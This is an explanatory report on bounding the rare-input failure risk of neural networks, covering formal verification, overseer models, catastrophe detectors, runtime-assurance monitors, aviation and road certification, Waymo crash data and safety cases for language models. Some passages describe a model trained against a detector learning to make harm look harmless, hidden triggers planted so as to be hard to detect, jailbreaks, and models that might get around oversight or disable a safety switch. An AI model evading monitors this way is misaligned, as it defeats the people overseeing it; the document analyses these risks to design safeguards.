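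Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will do much of the work. They concede that a system may need human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its knowledge into code that a verifier can check, and that some researchers think this would be too late. Dickson argues that AI mainly helps with finding proofs, while the hardest parts are modelling and measurement. Events since then partly support him. AI has improved quickly enough for ARIA to drop its plan for specialised models, but Ammann still treats modelling complex physical systems as an open research problem.

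A proof also can't show that the machine in front of a user is the one the proof describes. Dickson thinks checking this would take continuous physical inspection, and Ammann lists it among the problems the programme needs to solve.

A commenter replied that Dickson had attacked a much stronger claim than the proposals make. Building a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. The machine can compare each requested sequence with a list, and a proof that it never makes anything on the list is a proof about symbols. Dalrymple and colleagues include this example, along with AI hardware that only works in certain places.

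The reply is right about those examples, but the proposals go further. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe an AI system that checks whether any given DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to make only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans. Dickson's objections apply to both. A list of known pathogens can reduce the risk, but it doesn't bound the danger from unlisted ones.

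### Using an overseer as the specification

In 2018, Paul Christiano suggested three ways to verify a network without writing a full specification by hand, though he thought none of them was satisfactory alone. One is to train a model of an overseer, such as a person who can recognise catastrophic answers, and use that model as the specification. This model can be slow because it doesn't have to run when the system is in use. A verifier would prove that a faster network never gives an answer the slow model would reject. The proof is only as reliable as the slow model, which might misclassify rare cases.

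Another approach is to build the overseer in stages. Developers start with a trusted model that can only handle simple questions, and let many copies of it work together as a stronger but slower overseer. They then train a single fast model to do the same work, verify it, and repeat with copies of the new model. Small errors can grow quickly over these rounds. If a group of ten copies fails whenever one of them does, a failure rate of one in a billion could reach about one in a thousand after six rounds.

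Christiano also suggests giving an imaginary attacker more freedom than any real input allows. If this attacker can't cause a failure, no real input can. CROWN uses the same principle when it allows a unit to take any value between two lines, including values that no input produces. Christiano would extend the catastrophe detector to such impossible cases, but it is unclear how to decide whether an impossible pattern of activity counts as a catastrophe.

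Rohin Shah objected that people can't write down a good specification of what they want. Verification could still pass a guarantee from one model to another, but he thought this would take a great deal of computation, because most methods assume the specification is fast to consult. Christiano replied that a somewhat slower specification should only make verification somewhat slower, and that proving an easy property of a complex network might add little to the computation needed for training. Shah agreed that the computation required isn't always prohibitive. Current verifiers still struggle with tiny transformers, and a useful model of an overseer would probably have billions of weights, so researchers are a long way from being able to test this hope.

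### Building a catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center also needs a catastrophe detector for its estimates, and says it doesn't yet know how to build one. By default, it would use a weaker, trusted AI model to examine the actions of the stronger model M. The weaker model could take more time than M, question M about each part of an action, run experiments and flag anything it didn't understand.

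The detector doesn't have to be very accurate. In a discussion of the plan, a reply on the Center's behalf says that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe might be enough. Let c be the lowest chance that C catches a catastrophe of any kind. Then

true risk ≤ Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] / c

If c is one in a million, bounding the true risk at one in a billion requires showing that C raises an alarm on at most one in 10¹⁵ inputs. By the rule of three, that would take about three quadrillion trials without an alarm, so such a weak detector is useful only if calculations from the weights can bound much lower alarm rates than sampling can. False alarms count toward the limit too, so a false-alarm rate of one in a trillion would be a thousand times too high.

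If C can never catch some kind of catastrophe, c is zero and there is no bound. Training M against C could create such a blind spot, because M can avoid alarms either by doing no harm or by making harm look harmless. The Center hopes to distinguish these cases by analysing why an action looked harmless.

A participant in the discussion suggested that the trusted model could provide most of the protection without any estimate of tail risk. If a single quick run of the model can recognise a catastrophe, developers can run it on every output and block the ones it flags. The Center's side replied that blocking an action may be unsafe when there is no safe alternative. The suggestion seems strong for chatbots, which can usually refuse. A detector that reasons at length may need too much compute to run on every output, but it is also much harder to analyse. A model with 32 layers that writes 1,000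 tokens of reasoning performs 32,000 layer computations, and the Center's methods already have trouble with much shallower networks.

### When D leaves out a source of inputs

Suppose that the tail risk under D is at most one in a billion, but that one input in a thousand comes from a source that D doesn't include. These could be automated messages from a new app. If the network fails on a share r of the new inputs, then

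actual risk ≤ 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × r

The table applies this to the invented traffic of 12 billion messages a week.

| Share of new inputs that fail (r) | Upper bound on the actual risk | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a billion | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 120,000 |
| All of them | 1 in 1,000 | 12 million |

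The original guarantee places no limit on r, so it supports only the bound in the last row, which is a million times weaker than the bound for D. Developers can bound r by testing once they have samples from the new source, but not before they know the source exists.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening. They say its failure rate under the same conditions is probably less than one per million miles. The rate could be higher, because a car that failed exactly that often would have a 37% chance of such a run, and the 95% upper bound is three failures per million miles. The figure may also stop applying if other drivers become more aggressive as they get used to self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that some distribution shift will occur, because powerful AI is likely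 to create new situations.

### When someone chooses the inputs

An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random. Suppose a network fails on only one prompt, which has a probability of one in a billion under D. If someone posts that prompt online, 1,000 people might send it the following week and cause 1,000 failures, even though the bound for D is still correct. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

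Developers could include attackers in D, as the Alignment Research Center does when it treats a red team as a source of inputs. But attackers respond to the network. When developers fix one weakness, attackers try others, so D changes whenever M does. If an attacker can choose any input in a set S, the relevant quantity is

worst-case risk = the largest r(x) for any x in S

where r(x) is now the probability of a failure on the single input x. For the network in the example, it is 100% if S includes the prompt.

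Developers might instead try to show that an attacker with limited time is unlikely to find an input that causes a failure. This requires predicting how attackers will search, and it doesn't help against someone who already knows such an input. An attacker who planted a hidden trigger in the model, for example, wouldn't need to search for it, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that such a trigger can be made cryptographically hard for others to detect.

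### Guarantees over many distributions

Developers who don't know D exactly can ask for a bound that holds for every distribution in a set. For example, suppose users write in five languages and the share of messages in each keeps changing. If the tail risk is at most one in a billion in each language, it is at most one in a billion for any mixture of them. Testing each language at 99% confidence gives at least 95% confidence in all five bounds together. This takes about 4.6 billion clean trials per language, or 23 billion in total, compared with three billion for one fixed mixture. The guarantee holds however the shares change, but it doesn't cover a sixth language.

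A different set of distributions allows any input to be up to k times as common as under D, so the tail risk can be at most k times as high. With k = 100, a bound of one in a billion across the set requires a bound of one in 100 billion under D. No distribution in this set can produce inputs that have no chance of occurring under D.

To cover entirely new inputs, the set can allow an unknown source to supply up to a share δ of them. If b is the bound under D, the risk can then be as high as

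(1 − δ) × b + δ

because the unknown source might supply only inputs on which the network fails. A bound of one in a billion therefore requires δ to be less than one in a billion, which allows almost no new inputs, unless developers can also prove something about how the network handles them.

A proof that the network fails on no input in S covers every distribution on S, including one chosen by an attacker. For ACAS Xu, S can be a box of distances, angles and speeds. For a chatbot, S could be every text up to a certain length, which is just as easy to specify. But the proof would then need a definition of harm that correctly classifies every possible answer.

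## Whether the network itself needs the guarantee

We may not need a definition of harm that classifies every possible answer if something outside the network can stop its failures from doing damage. When safety engineers can't verify a component, they often leave it uncertified and prove something about the simpler parts around it. With this approach, M(x) in the definition of tail risk stands for the action the whole system takes, after any check or override. The network can fail fairly often as long as its failures rarely turn into actions.

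### Handing control to a simpler controller

The usual design is called runtime assurance. A complex controller, such as a neural network, runs the system most of the time. When a monitor detects that the system is close to an unsafe state, a switch hands control to a simple backup controller. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) certifies the backup controller and the module that decides when to switch, but not the complex controller.

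*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull upwards.

An invented car shows what engineers have to prove. It is heading for a wall at 20 metres per second. A neural network chooses the acceleration, up to 3 metres per second per second, and the brakes can slow the car by 5. The monitor checks the distance ten times a second. Stopping from speed v takes v²/10 metres, which is 40 metres at the current speed. The worst the network can do between two checks is accelerate as hard as possible. That brings the car 2.0 metres closer and raises its speed to 20.3, from which stopping takes 41.2 metres. The monitor must therefore brake unless the distance is at least

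2.0 + 41.2 = 43.2 metres

If the monitor applies this rule at every speed, the car never hits the wall, whatever the network does. The proof takes a few lines of arithmetic and doesn't use the weights, so it covers every rare input and every hidden trigger. Proving the same thing about the network would mean following its commands step by step, which is hard for current verifiers even with small controllers.

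The proof still holds only if the monitor measures the distance correctly, the brakes work as assumed, and the network cannot delay the monitor or disable the switch. If the measured distance can be wrong by a metre, the threshold has to rise to 44.2 metres. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. Stopping from 20.3 metres per second would then take 103 metres, and the car would hit the wall.

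Some backup controllers are too complex to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. The system accepts a new command only if it can confirm that a safe backup plan would still exist afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

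### Where the argument fails

The backup controller needs a safe state to aim for. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and even a stopped car can be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes how, in October 2025, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo car onto a freeway near San Francisco that it wasn't qualified to use. The car stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV tried to pass it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto a road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

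Each use of the backup adds some risk. Suppose a monitor stops a car once in 1,000 hours, and one stop in 10,000 causes a serious crash. Even if the network never makes a mistake, the stops alone cause a serious crash once in 10 million hours. That is a hundred times more often than once in a billion hours.

The monitor also has to detect the danger. A radar can measure the distance to a wall, but detecting pedestrians may require a second neural network. If both networks were trained on similar images, both could miss the same unusual pedestrian. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which applies the architecture to perception, warns that duplicated components remain vulnerable to shared design faults, and that such faults are common in learned components. Using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor makes shared faults less likely.

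Finally, the danger has to be detectable while there is still time to act. If a chatbot gives subtly wrong advice about a medicine, the harm may come days later, where no monitor can detect it.

### Redundancy and shared failures

Engineers also reduce risk by giving two channels the same job, so that the system fails only when both do. If each channel fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one in 100 million. In general,

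Pr[both fail] = Pr[A fails] × Pr[B fails, given that A fails]

The table shows the effect of dependence when each channel has a failure rate of 10⁻⁴.

| Share of A's failures that also defeat B | Rate at which both fail |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent) | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100% | 10⁻⁴ |

An overlap of 1% makes the pair fail a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Improving B on ordinary inputs doesn't help if the overlap stays the same. Rare inputs make overlap more likely, because both channels receive the same strange scene at the same moment.

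Testing whether A and B fail on the same inputs takes as much work as testing the pair directly. To claim a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸, someone has to show that B fails on at most one in 10,000 of the inputs on which A fails. By the rule of three, this takes 30,000 such inputs on which B works. Since A fails once in 10,000 draws from D, collecting them takes about 300 million draws, the same number as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli encountered this problem in 1993 with separately written programs. Engineers could produce failures of A deliberately, but those might not resemble the failures that occur on draws from D.

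Redundancy still helps. If the second channel fails on 10% of the inputs where the first fails, the pair fails a tenth as often as the first channel alone. But a claimed failure rate of one in 100 million needs an argument about why the channels fail, based for example on a physical difference between radar and cameras.

### What aviation and road authorities accept

Aviation standards assign each component a level from A to E according to the harm its failure could cause. Level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level D is for minor ones. So far, authorities have mostly dealt with the tail risk of neural networks by keeping them out of the most critical levels.

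Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare European and American policy from the point of view of three aerospace companies in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will initially exclude machine learning from levels A and B, and will accept only networks that finish learning before they enter service. Level C covers major failures, which regulators usually want to be rarer than one in 100,000 flight hours. About 300,000 hours without a failure would support that figure.

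EASA also does not lower a network's level just because the network is part of a larger system, so the network has to meet the full requirements of its assigned level. This seems to leave little room for a pure Simplex argument, in which the complex controller needs no certificate.

For unfamiliar inputs, EASA asks in its guidance for quantified generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network performs on new data than on the data developers used to build it. Such bounds normally concern average error over D, so a network can satisfy one and still fail badly on a rare input. EASA also asks how the network behaves in adverse conditions and under small changes to its input. MLEAP, a research project for EASA, studied ways to check whether a dataset is complete and how to handle corner cases.

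This guidance has not settled the role of formal verification. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA was still exploring formal methods and runtime monitors as acceptable evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023) had found that formal verification tools needed to scale better before engineers could use them on machine learning.

EASA is still developing its binding rules for AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a three-month consultation on a first proposal and planned a second for 2026. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety, which suggests that the safety targets for networks will be at least as strict as those for other equipment.

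The industry standard ARP6983/ED-324 is meant to fill a gap in existing standards. Testers of conventional flight software check that their tests have run every part of the code, but this check shows almost nothing for a neural network, because a single input exercises every neuron to some degree. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue limited to supervised learning that stops before deployment, at level C or below. It treats safety as meeting performance thresholds with an accepted level of error, gives no figure for failures on rare inputs, and doesn't mention formal verification. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The presentation gives June 2026 as the publication target, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives December 31, 2026.

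The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), prefers to learn from individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is at level D because the pilot makes the decision. The pilot serves as both monitor and backup controller, which works in this case because the pilot has plenty of time to reject a bad suggestion.

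For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, calls for a reasoned argument that the AI components are safe enough. It builds on ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. Developers who follow ISO 21448 have to search for dangerous scenarios they don't yet know about and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which they can't do by searching alone.

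### What driverless miles can show

Driving shows how far a record of real use can support a claim about rare failures. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than the human one. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the answer is

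ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would occur, and would take the same cars 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release. Injury rates require much less driving to estimate, and a few million miles can be enough.

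By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in that calculation. It publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers in the same areas. The table's crash counts and upper bounds are calculated from Waymo's figures.

| Worst outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | 95% upper bound | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
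| Any reported injury | about 183 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment | about 80 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The bounds come from the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several earlier mileage calculations for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes.

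These data support a strong claim about serious crashes, because even the upper bound is about a seventh of the human rate. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require, and outsiders can download the data. Understanding AI looked at 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

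The data are much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Fatal crashes count as serious ones, so the bound of 0.03 per million miles covers them too, but it is more than twice the national rate of 0.011 deaths per million miles. If none of the crashes had been fatal, the bound would be about equal to the national rate. Showing a tenth of the national rate would take about 2.75 billion miles without a death. Understanding AI estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in seven months, and at that pace that would take about 16 years.

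Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but these crashes can't reveal a fatal mistake that only a driverless car would make.

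The record also covers the whole service, not just the networks. It combines many versions of the software and hardware, comes from cities with little snow, and includes cars that can get information from a remote worker in unusual situations. Passengers have no reason to care which part keeps them safe, but the record doesn't show how the networks would perform without remote help, in snow, or after the next update. Phil Koopman, in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), calls Kalra and Paddock's paper dated because later work has explored many limits to using such a calculation to conclude that the cars are acceptably safe.

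### Language models and safety cases

Waymo uses its crash data to check its cars after release, but it relies on a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and discusses how to make such arguments for the most capable AI systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

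A developer can sometimes avoid the problem of rare inputs by arguing that the model isn't capable of the harm. If no prompt can get it to design a dangerous virus, a rare prompt can't either. But the evidence that no prompt can comes from a search, which may have missed one that does. Once a model is capable of the harm, the argument has to rest on safeguards around the model.

Some of these safeguards work like the braking car's monitor. Suppose a language model buys supplies for a company, and a small program outside the model rejects any payment that would take the day's total above $100. A proof that this program works correctly shows that the account can lose at most $100 a day, whatever prompt the model receives, provided the model has no other way to use the account. But the proof doesn't cover what the model writes, so the model could still persuade an employee to pay a fraudulent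 bill from another account.

For harm that depends on what words mean, the monitor is usually another language model. If the first model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 messages and the monitor misses 1% of those answers, one message in a million is a harmful answer that gets through. At the hypothetical 12 billion messages a week, that is 12,000 harmful answers. If the monitor missed only one harmful answer in 10,000, 120 would still get through each week. Both figures could be far too low if attackers search for weaknesses.

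A chatbot can usually refuse to answer, which is a fairly simple safe state, but a model that carries out long tasks may not have one. If a monitor stops it halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system, doctors may be unable to use either the old system or the new one. The monitor would need a tested way to undo the work, and some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

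OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A safety case would still have to argue that this process makes a particular model safe enough. Because models might get around oversight, the framework also covers some that OpenAI uses only internally. The proof for the braking car assumed that the network couldn't disable the switch. For a model that can write and run code, that assumption needs its own evidence, which has to cover rare inputs too.
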